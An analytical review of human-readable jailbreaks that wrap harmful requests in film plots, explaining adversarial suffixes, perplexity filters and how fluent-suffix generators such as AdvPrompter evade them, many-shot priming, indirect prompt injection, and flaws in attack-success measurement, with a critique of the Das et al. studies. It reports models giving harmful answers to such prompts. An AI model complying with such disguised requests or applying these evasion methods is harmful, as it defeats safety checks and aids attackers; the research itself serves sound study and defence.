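# Human-readable adversarial prompts with situational context, and the risk to language models on social media

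## What is a human-readable adversarial prompt, and what does situational context add?

A human-readable adversarial prompt is fluent, ordinary-looking text that gets a language model to give an answer its safety training should make it refuse. It is one form of jailbreak, the general name for any input that gets such an answer. Some jailbreaks are strings of characters that no person would write, while others read like a message from a novelist or a film fan because the writer has set the harmful request in a scene, a story or some other situation. That setting is the situational context. Das, Raff and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts*, studied the subject because companies were building language models into social media platforms. They argued that automated filters and human reviewers would find it harder to catch an innocuous-looking attack there.

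### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Its developers train it on huge quantities of text from the internet, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this text contains a good deal of objectionable material. A base model has not been trained to refuse requests, so if it is given the opening line of a burglar's manual, it will continue with the most likely next line.

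The developers then train the model further, on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, to answer questions and decline harmful requests. The part that teaches it to decline is called refusal training. It makes some answers improbable, but it does not give the model a list of forbidden topics to look up, and it probably leaves much of what the model learned earlier in place. Chat models also usually pick their words with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

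Developers also put safeguards around the model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, describe external systems that block inputs or outputs in predefined categories. One such system is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or disallowed. A harmful request can therefore fail because a classifier blocks the prompt, the model refuses, or a classifier blocks the answer.

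In *A new AI game*, published less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described a game in which the player asks the chatbot for ideas for crimes, gets a polite refusal, and then tries to persuade it to answer. One of his tips was to present the question as help with the evil characters in a novel. He also noticed that context could make the model harder to persuade. A chat that opened with the bare request became "significantly harder to trick", since the model treats earlier messages as context for later ones.

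### Three kinds of attack text

An adversarial suffix is a string that an automated search finds and an attacker appends to a harmful request. In Zou and colleagues' method, a program tries replacing single tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) and keeps the replacements that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Once the model has begun that way, it tends to give the rest of the harmful answer. The search does not favour readable text, so the result is usually gibberish. The search requires white-box access to at least one model, meaning access to its internal parameters, but Zou and colleagues found that the strings often worked on closed commercial models too. A person who reads such a request immediately sees that something is odd, and a filter can detect it by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model.

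People can write fluent prompts without such equipment. Fortune (2023) described the early writers as anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. Shen and colleagues identified 1,405 jailbreaks, from 803 user accounts, among 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the accounts (632) shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

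A readable prompt can still be conspicuous. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of a regular prompt, and many of the famous ones openly tell the model to drop its rules. A moderator would recognise one of those in seconds. Das and colleagues use film plots to attempt something harder, which is to write prompts that a moderator could read without noticing anything suspicious.

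In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the person using the model. The attacker plants an instruction in a web page, post or profile, and the model reads it while working for a user who may never see it. Willison reports that Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2024 against Claude Computer Use, a demo in which Anthropic's model operates a desktop computer. The attack was a web page with one plain sentence asking the machine to download and run a program.

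Willison (2024) has complained that people keep confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. A planted instruction is often fluent, so distinguishing it from a readable jailbreak requires knowing who wrote the text and on whose behalf the model is reading it. This is harder on a social platform, where a model may answer one user while reading posts by many others.

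### What situational context adds

If a user asks a chat model how the robbery in a bank heist film unfolds, the model should summarize the plot, but it should refuse to turn the same robbery into a plan for robbing a real bank. The two requests may differ by only a handful of words, since both can include the film's title, an account of the plot and the word "robbery".

Das, Raff and Gaur (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Adversarial Prompt Attack on Large Language Models with Situational Context*, built their prompts around this overlap. Each prompt consists of a harmful request, an adversarial insertion, and the overview of a film's plot from a public database, in that order. The insertion is a harmless-looking sentence that a language model derived from a nonsensical suffix. They chose crime films because they reasoned that the genre already inclines a model towards the subject, and they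 picked well-known ones, which were probably in the model's training data. The later, larger study adds horror and war films.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, classifies narratives as "intent concealment", along with academic framing and hypothetical scenarios. That label fits Willison's novelist well but fits the film-plot prompts less well, because Das and colleagues made sure that each prompt asked for something to be done in real life. The purpose of these prompts is obvious, and the plot adds details and a familiar cultural setting. We therefore can't tell whether the plot makes a difference until someone compares such a prompt with the same request without the plot.

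### Readable attacks came first

Users had been writing readable jailbreaks for months before nonsensical suffixes appeared. The film-plot studies describe attacks on language models as traditionally relying on nonsensical strings, which is roughly true of the academic literature of 2023 and early 2024. Shen and colleagues date the spread of readable jailbreaks to the day ChatGPT was released. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, users had been getting prohibited answers through role play since December 2022, most famously by having the chatbot play a different AI with no rules. One Reddit forum devoted to such prompts gained 12,800 members in six months.

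In July 2023, Zou and colleagues presented their suffixes as a departure from earlier attacks. They wrote that existing jailbreaks relied on human ingenuity to set up scenarios that lead a model astray, and that automatic searches for attacks had mostly been disappointing.

Automated methods for writing readable prompts followed in October 2023. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) distinguished two kinds of jailbreak, in terms that much of the field now uses. Token-level jailbreaks optimise the individual tokens of the input, usually producing text that no reader can interpret. Prompt-level jailbreaks use meaningful language to trick the model, and until then had taken a lot of human labour. Chao, Robey and colleagues automated this work with a second language model, which proposes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a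 score, and revises the prompt. Their system needs only black-box access (the ability to send text and read the reply) and used at most 90 queries per request, against roughly 256,000 for the suffix search they compared it with. Takemoto's *All in How You Ask for It* (January 2024) reported an even simpler method, which repeatedly rewrote a harmful question in harmless-sounding language and ran on an ordinary computer.

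The first film-plot study came out in July 2024. It combined the two lines of work, since its insertion was an optimised suffix turned into an English sentence.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most quantitative claims about jailbreaks are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer under a stated rule. The judge that applies this rule can be a person, a list of refusal phrases, or a judge model, which is a language model that scores how harmful an answer is. Das and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge that scored answers from 1 to 5. With a scale like this, readers also need to know which scores count as success.

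Even "share of attempts" conceals a choice. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of jailbreak defences from 2026, divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the usual unit is the attacker's goal, meaning one harmful request, and that many studies count a goal as met if any of several tries at it succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

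$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier team's comparison, which reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a suffix attack. The team's method took the best of 392 answers to each request, while the suffix attack got a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up, and reached 83%. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but a jailbreak that takes many tries should beat plain repetition before anyone credits its wording.

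How success is defined can affect an attack's reported success rate more than the choice of attack does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a judge model checked for specific and convincing harmful content. The team read one model's 50 final answers and found that 31 were the request translated back into English.

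Judge models also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers, about half of them real jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%; it wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless answers and missed 7% of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47%. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks. At those error rates, if exactly half of the same set of answers were harmful, the measured attack success rate would be about 55% with GPT-4 as the judge and 30% with Llama Guard.

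A high attack success rate can also mislead if some of the test requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included questions about dating apps and how adult websites charge subscribers, and answering these is not a safety failure. Hong and colleagues found that some attacks have low success rates because the target model cannot carry out the disguised task, so a low rate is weak evidence that the model is safe.

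Answers written as stories seem especially hard to score. One of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested wraps the request in a science-fiction scenario. For that attack, their judge model counted 56 of 150 cases (37.3%) as successes, while a classifier trained on human preferences between answers counted none. The team had no independent labels for the individual answers, so it could not tell which of the two was wrong.

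## Why are nonsensical adversarial strings easy to filter, and why does fluent text pass?

A filter can catch most adversarial suffixes from the text's perplexity alone, without considering what the request is about. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and in 2023 this looked like a promising defence. But a perplexity filter does very little against jailbreaks in ordinary language, and researchers soon found ways to make the suffixes fluent too.

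### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a text one token at a time, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To compute the perplexity of a text, a filter takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, *Breaking the Assumptions* writes this as

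$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given all the tokens before it.

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 1/0.05, or 20. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. If every token has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 10,000. In real texts, the probability varies from token to token, so perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

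Perplexity, read as the number of choices per token, also explains why an unconstrained search ends in gibberish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in several open models of 2023, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. If ordinary prose offers about 20 plausible choices at each step, only about $10^{26}$ of them read like prose, so a search that ignores fluency will almost never produce one. But $10^{26}$ is still a huge number, so there may be many readable suffixes that work, if someone can find them.

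Optimised suffixes do have high perplexity, as this reasoning suggests. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed one of the first perplexity filters in 2023, found that nearly 90% of the suffixes from Zou and colleagues' method scored above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions*.

### Whole texts and short windows

The simplest filter computes one score for the whole prompt and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Its weakness is that a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of nonsense. Take 180 fluent tokens with a typical probability of 0.05 and add 20 nonsense tokens with a typical probability of 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole text is

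$$\exp\left(\frac{180 \ln 20 + 20 \ln 10{,}000}{200}\right) \approx 37.$$

This is less than twice the score of the fluent part alone, and plenty of harmless prompts would score higher.

A windowed filter avoids the problem by splitting the text into short windows, scoring each one and blocking the prompt if any window scores too high. *Broken-Token* (2025), which proposes counting characters per token to catch obfuscated prompts, describes this as detection below the level of the prompt. If each window is ten tokens long, a run of 20 nonsense tokens always fills at least one window completely, however much fluent text surrounds it. The table applies both filters to the same invented numbers.

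| Text | Score of the whole text | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fluent tokens | 20 | 20 |
| 20 fluent tokens, then 20 nonsense tokens | 447 | 10,000 |
| 180 fluent tokens, then 20 nonsense tokens | 37 | 10,000 |
| 400 fluent tokens, then 20 nonsense tokens | 27 | 10,000 |

The last row is relevant to situational context. Even if the attacker left the suffix nonsensical, a film plot of a few hundred words would hide it from almost any whole-text filter, though a windowed filter would still find it.

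*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of filter against Zou and colleagues' suffixes on five small open models. The windowed filter caught every attack. The whole-text filter caught every attack on four of the models and missed 1% on the fifth. It probably did so well because the benchmark's harmful requests are single sentences, which leave little fluent text to dilute the suffix.

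### False alarms

The filters also flagged many harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues ran them on ordinary instructions from a public test set. Averaged over the five models, the whole-text filter flagged 6.3% of these instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model computed the scores. The team rounded the error rate to one harmless query in ten and called it untenable for a filter that drops whatever it flags.

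The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If one message in a thousand is an attack, and the windowed filter catches every attack but also flags 8.9% of the other messages, it would raise about 89 false alarms for each real attack. Jain and colleagues suggested using the filter more modestly, by passing high-scoring prompts to other defences or treating a high score as one piece of evidence that a user is malicious.

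Some kinds of harmless text are more likely than others to have high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that code, web links and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold or window size may not suit every topic. The paper lists this as a limitation and does not report a measurement of it. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon to the list. An error message pasted in by a programmer could easily score higher than a request in plain English for help with a crime.

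Short windows help a filter catch a suffix, but they also make it more likely to flag a long harmless text, since one odd stretch is enough. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case of this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They examined 21 cases in which an attack had added a suffix to a text to make a classifier mislabel it, using tokens to which a small language model gave high probability. In all 21, the original text already contained a ten-token window with a perplexity of 300,000 or more, and the suffix raised the highest window score in only two. They concluded that any threshold would either miss many attacks or flag many unaltered texts. They thought the filter could be useful alongside other defences, but not on its own.

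Such a filter is still worth running, provided that something else handles the prompts it flags wrongly and the attacks it misses. It removes one class of attack, and Shi and colleagues point out that it may add almost no computation, because a model already calculates these probabilities when it processes the text.

### How attackers added fluency to the search

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to find a suffix that both works and reads well. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding a term for low perplexity to the search objective. With the search method available in 2023, giving fluency more weight made the suffixes less effective, until the attack did worse than the bare harmful request. At the highest weight where the attack was still useful, almost all the suffixes passed the whole-text filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The team took this as a hopeful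 sign for defenders but left open whether someone would build a better optimiser.

An answer came within two months. *AutoDAN* (2023) starts from the observation that a perplexity filter checks whether a prompt is readable. The filter removes the unreadable prompts that automated searches produced at the time, so its method builds readable ones from scratch, still using the target model's internal parameters to guide the search. (An unrelated method with the same name evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, and papers on jailbreaks cite both.)

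AutoDAN has to run a new search for each suffix. In *AdvPrompter* (2024), Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead trained a second language model to read a harmful request and write a suffix for it. Once trained, this model produces a suffix in one or two seconds, compared with their estimate of 20 minutes to several hours for earlier methods. It also adapts the suffix to the request, so that the two read as one sentence. Training requires the probabilities that the target model gives to its possible answers, but not the target model's internal parameters, and the suffixes often work on closed models as well. Das and colleagues later used AdvPrompter to produce insertions for their film-plot prompts.

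AdvPrompter's training objective balances compliance and fluency by giving each candidate suffix two scores. The first measures how likely the target model is to give the answer the attacker wants when the suffix is added, with most of the emphasis on the opening words of agreement. The second uses a base model's probabilities to measure how natural the suffix is as a continuation of the request. A weight sets how much compliance the training gives up for a given gain in fluency.

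The approach works so well against the filter because of the second score. Paulus and colleagues compute it by adding up the negative log probabilities of the suffix's tokens, the same sum used in the formula for perplexity. The attacker is therefore optimising almost exactly the quantity that the defender measures. Measuring it with a different language model doesn't help the defender much, because text with low perplexity under one model usually has low perplexity under another.

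This trade-off also seems to produce human-sounding text. Paulus and colleagues report that their suffixes resemble the phrases people add to requests by hand, although nobody guided the training towards such phrases. Presumably the suffixes sound this way because the base model learned from text that people wrote.

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) handles the same trade between effectiveness and naturalness with a threshold. It searches for the suffix most likely to make the target model comply, among those whose naturalness is above a set level. A weighted trade can accept a somewhat odd suffix if it is very effective, but a threshold excludes any suffix below it, however well it works. GASP also needs less access to the target model than AdvPrompter does, since it learns only from the text of the model's replies.

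Basani and Zhang also tested readability with 52 participants, mostly university students, who saw 20 prompts from four attack methods without being told which method produced each one. About 79% of the participants rated GASP's prompts the easiest to read, and 16% chose AdvPrompter's. Participants more often flagged prompts from the less readable methods as adversarial. This is decent evidence that the text is fluent to people as well as to language models, but it doesn't show that a moderator would let the prompts through. In this type of attack, the harmful request comes first and in plain words, so someone who reads the whole message can still see it, however fluent the suffix is.

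Defenders can also use attack generators such as AdvPrompter. Paulus and colleagues used it to generate a large set of attacks, then trained the target models to refuse them. This training made the models more resistant to AdvPrompter's attacks, and their scores on a test of general knowledge stayed high.

### What the filter does to fluent attacks

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) gives the most direct comparison, between suffixes built from text to which the target model assigned high probability and suffixes from Zou and colleagues' method. Among the suffixes whose scores are listed individually, the median perplexity was 23 for the fluent ones and 29,885 for the nonsensical ones. These medians come from only five fluent and three nonsensical suffixes, and some of Li and Liu's other suffixes were less fluent, with perplexities of around 700 and 3,000. Still, the medians differ by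 a factor of more than a thousand, which is too large a gap for any plausible choice of other examples to close.

Li and Liu then put a whole-text perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 in front of 13 open models. They had eight suffixes of each type and counted a request as a success if any of the eight worked. The filter cut the attack success rate of the nonsensical suffixes from 64.7% to 1.0%, but that of the fluent suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%. When they computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older and unrelated model, the filter was less effective against the nonsensical suffixes, which had a 13.9% success rate. The rate for the fluent suffixes barely changed, at 76.4%.

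Their results also differ from those of 2023 in how much fluency weakened the attack. Jain and colleagues had found that it removed most of the attack's strength, but by 2025 it apparently did not weaken the attack at all. With a single suffix per request, the two methods did about equally well, at roughly 31%.

A perplexity threshold chosen to catch one type of nonsense can miss another. The success rate of Li and Liu's third type of suffix, made of random characters, fell only from 54.4% to 52.7% under the filter. The random string they list had a perplexity of 871, just under the threshold. Its perplexity was probably this low because random characters come from a small set, so a model that has recognised the pattern can give each character a probability of around one in a hundred. The optimised suffixes draw on rare tokens from the entire vocabulary.

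A defender can do better by setting the threshold from real traffic. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) calibrated a filter to flag 1% of 735 prompts from real users. The filter caught all the random-looking attacks in the study and about two thirds of those that a language model had made more natural. Automatically generated text is often only roughly fluent, so a well-calibrated filter can still make such attacks harder. But a one-in-three chance of passing the filter is enough for an attacker who can try again.

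Shi and colleagues found a sharper division between nonsensical and readable attacks when they tested instructions planted in emails that a Gemini model reads for a user. Their filter caught 75% of the nonsensical attacks on one Gemini 1.5 model and 68% on another, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless emails. It caught none of the attacks from the two methods that wrote readable text. The attacks aimed to steal private data rather than to get a harmful answer, but a perplexity filter scores only how predictable the text is, so the result should carry over to jailbreaks.

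Fluent attacks can have lower perplexity than the harmless text around them. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied documents that an attacker plants in a collection which a model searches before answering. In a set of financial texts, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the legitimate ones. If you drew one document of each kind at random, the planted one would have the higher perplexity only about 20% of the time. Reversing the filter to block low-perplexity text would mostly remove the best-written legitimate documents.

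Automated methods produced all of these attacks, and several of those methods were designed to get past the filter. People who write jailbreaks by hand also get past it, without trying to. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested a perplexity filter on readable jailbreaks from a collection of 100, gathered from more than 40 public sources. Nobody had tuned these prompts to get past a particular defence. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 test records.

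Perplexity measures how strange a text's wording is, not how harmful its meaning is. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a standard benchmark of harmful requests, so every request in the benchmark passes the whole-text filter when it has no suffix. This was a sensible choice, because the filter was meant to detect the suffix and the model's refusal training was meant to handle the request. But once an attacker replaces the suffix with ordinary English, or with the plot of a film, the filter has nothing left to detect, and stopping the prompt is then up to the model itself and to classifiers that respond to what a text means.

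## What did the film-plot experiments do, and what do their numbers show?

In two studies, Das, Raff and Gaur tested whether refusal training stops readable prompts built around film plots. The first is a short paper from July 2024. The second, larger study came out in December 2024, and a May 2025 revision added a fourth author, Aman Chadha of Amazon Web Services. In both studies, some models gave answers that a GPT-4 judge scored 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. But the larger study's tables show no sign that the adversarial insertion made such answers more likely, and neither study seems to have tested what the film plot contributes.

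### How the researchers built the prompts

Each prompt opens by asking plainly for instructions on carrying out the film's crime in real life. Das and colleagues took the film summaries from a public dataset of 1,000 films. The summary in their printed example is a single sentence, so the situational context in these prompts can be very brief. They expected the context to help by letting the model use words from the film and fit its answer to the plot.

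To make the insertion in the first study, the researchers ran an existing random-search program against a small Llama 2 chat model to produce a nonsensical suffix. They then had GPT-3.5 turn the suffix into an English sentence, which was unrelated to crime or to any film. After trying the assembled prompt with two crime films, they had GPT-4 reword complete prompts for particular films so that the three parts would read as one text.

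The researchers wanted to find out how little technical skill an attacker needs. The only earlier method they knew of for turning a nonsensical suffix into readable text, by Wang and colleagues, required access to a model's internal parameters. They used ordinary language models for this step instead, and expected to succeed less often as a result. They call their strategy "optimization-free", but that describes only the conversion, because the nonsensical suffix was produced by optimisation.

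It's not clear why the converted sentence should work. The random search selected the suffix for the effect of its exact characters on Llama 2, and rewriting it as English replaces most of them. The first paper doesn't report testing whether the sentence kept any of the suffix's effect.

The paper's stated limitations make this more puzzling. Das and colleagues write that any change to the insertion's wording would make it ineffective, yet GPT-4 had reworded the prompts they collected as successes. Perhaps GPT-4 left the insertion alone and reworded only the text around it. Otherwise, the exact words can't matter as much as the researchers thought, and the insertion may not matter either. Running the same prompts without the insertion would test whether it matters, but the first study did not do this.

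### The test on a small Llama 2 model

The researchers first attacked a compressed version of Llama 2 chat with 7 billion parameters. This compression stores each parameter with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It can also change the model's behaviour slightly, so the results may not hold exactly for the uncompressed version.

The first paper mentions 22 prompts whose answers got the top score, but not how many prompts the researchers tried. The larger study gives a full count for this model, possibly from a different run. Of 209 prompts, 54 (26%) led to answers that the judge scored from 3 to 5, including 35 (17%) whose answers scored 5.

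The 17% result for Llama 2 chat is some of the better evidence in the two studies that such prompts can work, because the model has had refusal training and the prompts contained no examples of harmful answers. Llama 2 chat is also the model most likely to respond to the insertion, since the original suffix came from a search on it. But the 17% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have answered the request with only the film summary and not the insertion. Small Llama 2 models sometimes answer undisguised harmful requests, especially when asked repeatedly.

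### The transfer test

In the first study, the researchers then tried the prompts on five other models, placing worked examples before each new prompt. Each example paired an earlier film prompt with the harmful answer Llama 2 had given. This followed the many-shot jailbreaking of Anil and colleagues, which fills a prompt with examples of compliance until the target model continues the pattern. Das and colleagues began with all 22 of their top-scored examples, then looked for the smallest number that still worked.

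| Target model | Fewest worked examples | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma-7b | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 5 |
| phi-1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 4 |

The first paper's abstract describes this result as an attack produced in "as few as 1 attempt", but the table counts worked examples, and the paper does not report how many attempts each result took. The prompt that produced the harmful answers concerned one film, *The Godfather: Part II*. The test therefore shows that each of these models gave a harmful answer at least once, but not how often it would do so. The numbers also may not be very stable, since the count for Llama-3-8B was one worked example in the first study and two in the 2025 revision.

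The worked examples also make it hard to attribute the result to the film prompts. Showing a model someone else's harmful answer and asking for another is itself an attack, and it might have worked as well without the insertion or the film. The study has no comparison that separates the effect of the examples from that of the film prompts.

GPT-4 needed the most examples, and even with ten its answer scored only 4. Das and colleagues attribute this mainly to a limit on its output length rather than to robustness. That could be right for this answer, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 needed ten examples and GPT-3.5 only one. In the larger study, GPT-4 gave no answer that scored 5, which makes real resistance the more likely explanation.

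### The test on ten models

The larger study, by Das and colleagues, is closer to a proper measurement. They ran film prompts on ten models, added horror and war films to the crime films, and allowed up to three attempts. They generated the insertions with AdvPrompter, a model Meta trained to write suffixes, instead of having GPT-3.5 rewrite a single suffix.

Das and colleagues used AdvPrompter with its default sampling and with nucleus sampling. In nucleus sampling, a model picks each new token at random from the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. This produces more varied text than always picking the most likely token, but still excludes very unlikely ones. In the abstract of the December 2024 version, they say that nucleus sampling produces diverse suffixes and improves the attack on models like GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

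The study also includes a small control group of prompts with no insertion, which makes it possible to test the claims. The table below counts only answers that the judge scored 5.

| Prompts | Gemma-7b | GPT-3.5 | Other eight models | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insertion | 8 of 15 (53%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 11 of 120 (9.2%) | 22 of 150 (14.7%) |
| Insertion, nucleus sampling | 124 of 285 (43.5%) | 56 of 285 (19.6%) | 35 of 2,280 (1.5%) | 215 of 2,850 (7.5%) |

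If the insertion helped, the second row should have higher percentages than the first. GPT-3.5 did about equally badly in both conditions, and Gemma-7b gave somewhat fewer top-scored answers with the insertion. Across all ten models, the rate of top-scored answers fell by about half. Each model accounts for a tenth of the prompts in both rows, so a different mix of models can't explain the fall.

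The results still don't show that the insertion protects models. The sixfold drop among the eight less compliant models, from 9.2% to 1.5%, is a lot to attribute to one added sentence. An irrelevant sentence might distract a model, especially a small one, but it seems more likely that the two groups of prompts also differed in some other way, such as the choice of films or the number of attempts. If so, the comparison can't show either harm or benefit from the insertion.

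### How much could a small control group miss?

Fifteen control prompts per model is very few. For GPT-3.5, 3 successes in 15 give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 45%, so the data are reasonably compatible with any true rate in that range. If the true rate without the insertion were 7%, the insertion would have nearly tripled it, but if it were 45%, the insertion would have cut it by more than half. The interval for Gemma-7b runs from about 30% to 75%, so the insertion could have moderately raised that model's success rate too.

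Pooling the models narrows the intervals to about 10–21% without the insertion and about 7–9% with it. These intervals are too narrow because they treat every answer as independent, when answers from the same model or about the same film tend to resemble each other. So the pooled figures are decent evidence against a large general benefit from the insertion, but they don't rule out a benefit for particular models.

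Two models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, gave top-scored answers only when the prompt included an insertion. This seems to be the best evidence that the insertion had an effect, but two zeros in such a small control group are not surprising. The eight models in the third column of the table gave only 35 top-scored answers between them. Even if all 35 came from these two Llama models and the insertion made no difference to either, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that neither gave a top-scored answer to any of its 15 control prompts. The chance is higher if some of the 35 came from other models.

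The way the study counts attempts also makes its success rate unclear. For GPT-3.5 on war films, the results with nucleus sampling list 112 answers scored 4 or 5, but there were only 95 prompts. Some prompts must appear more than once, presumably because the study counted several attempts at the same prompt separately. If every prompt had three attempts and every answer counts, then the 215 answers scored 5 came from 8,550 answers, and the rate per answer was 2.5% rather than 7.5%. Either way, at most 7.5% of the prompts produced an answer scored 5.

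The comparison is fair only if the control prompts got the same number of attempts. If each control prompt had one attempt while the others had three, the insertion did even worse than the table suggests. If the control prompts had more attempts, or if the study counted their repeated successes differently, some of the gap would disappear.

The results also depend on which scores count as successes. GPT-3.5 had only 56 answers scored 5 across all three genres, so at least half of those 112 answers on war films must have scored 4. Counting 4s as successes, as the first study did, would at least double GPT-3.5's total. The insertion may turn some 3s into 4s without producing more 5s.

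### Did nucleus sampling help?

With AdvPrompter's default sampling, the ten models gave 184 top-scored answers to 2,400 prompts, a rate of 7.7%. Nucleus sampling produced 215 top-scored answers from 2,850 prompts, a rate of 7.5%. Its total was higher only because the researchers ran more prompts.

Both of these samples are large, so this comparison is much more precise than the one with the control group. If the answers are independent, the data are compatible with a change of roughly one and a half percentage points in either direction. The abstract's claim is about GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. The rates for those two models could have risen even though the pooled rate did not, but only if the rates for other models fell.

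More varied insertions could help an attacker in a way these rates don't capture. If one insertion fails on a given film, a very different one might be more likely to succeed than a similar one. Testing this would require giving each sampling method the same number of attempts and counting how many requests succeed at least once.

### Several of the targets were probably not trained to refuse

Gemma-7b gave 124 (58%) of the 215 top-scored answers in the nucleus-sampling test. Google's *Gemma Model Card* describes the model published under that name as the "base version" and lists a separate version trained to follow instructions. A base model has not learned to refuse, so a harmful answer from it does not mean that a jailbreak has defeated its safety training. This also explains why Gemma-7b answered more than half of the control prompts.

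The names Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and phi-1.5 also suggest base models. Meta normally adds "Instruct" to the names of its chat versions, and Microsoft released phi-1.5 without training it to follow instructions. The researchers may have used a chat version and shortened its name, but one of their observations suggests otherwise. In the first study, Das and colleagues list it as a limitation of Gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B that both repeated the worked examples in their answers after being told not to, which is what one would expect of a base model.

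If Gemma-7b, Llama-3-8B and phi-1.5 were all base models, only two of the transfer test's five targets had any refusal training. A base model that reads a worked example followed by a similar request tends to write a similar answer, whether or not the content is harmful. An attack's success on a base model is therefore little evidence of whether attacks transfer from one safety-trained model to another.

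Low harmfulness scores are also hard to interpret in the larger test. A chat model might score low because it refused, while a small base model might score low because it rambled, repeated the film summary, or started inventing another film. Only the refusal would be evidence of safety training. Ranking the ten models by their scores would therefore mix up how safe they are with how capable they are.

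If Gemma-7b is left out, 14 of the other nine models' 135 answers (10.4%) received the top score without the insertion, and 91 of 2,565 (3.5%) did with it. GPT-3.5 gave most of those 91 answers. Its 20% rate is probably the most informative figure in the larger study, because GPT-3.5 is a chat model with refusal training. It sometimes complied with an open request about a film's crime, and it did so about as often without the adversarial insertion.

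The researchers warned that any user could produce such attacks with little training or effort. If the insertion does nothing, the risk is in one respect worse than they described, because an attacker could skip the work of finding a suffix and deriving a sentence from it.

### How far can the judge's scores be trusted?

All of these results depend on GPT-4's scores. Das and colleagues checked those scores by having ten people rate 80 of the answers, and the people often gave lower scores than GPT-4 had. So some answers counted as fully harmful in the tables would probably seem less harmful to a human reader.

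The raters worked from the judge's files, so they may have seen its scores before choosing their own. If they did, the scores probably pulled their ratings towards GPT-4's, which would make the real disagreement larger than the check suggests. A better design would give raters the answers without the scores, mixed with some clear refusals.

Even a small error rate matters when most answers are harmless. If the judge gave a 5 to just 2% of the harmless answers in the nucleus-sampling test, those mistakes would account for about 54 of the 215 top scores, or a quarter. Errors at that level could explain every top score for the eight models with a top-score rate of only 1.5%. The much higher rates for GPT-3.5 and Gemma-7b would be harder to explain this way.

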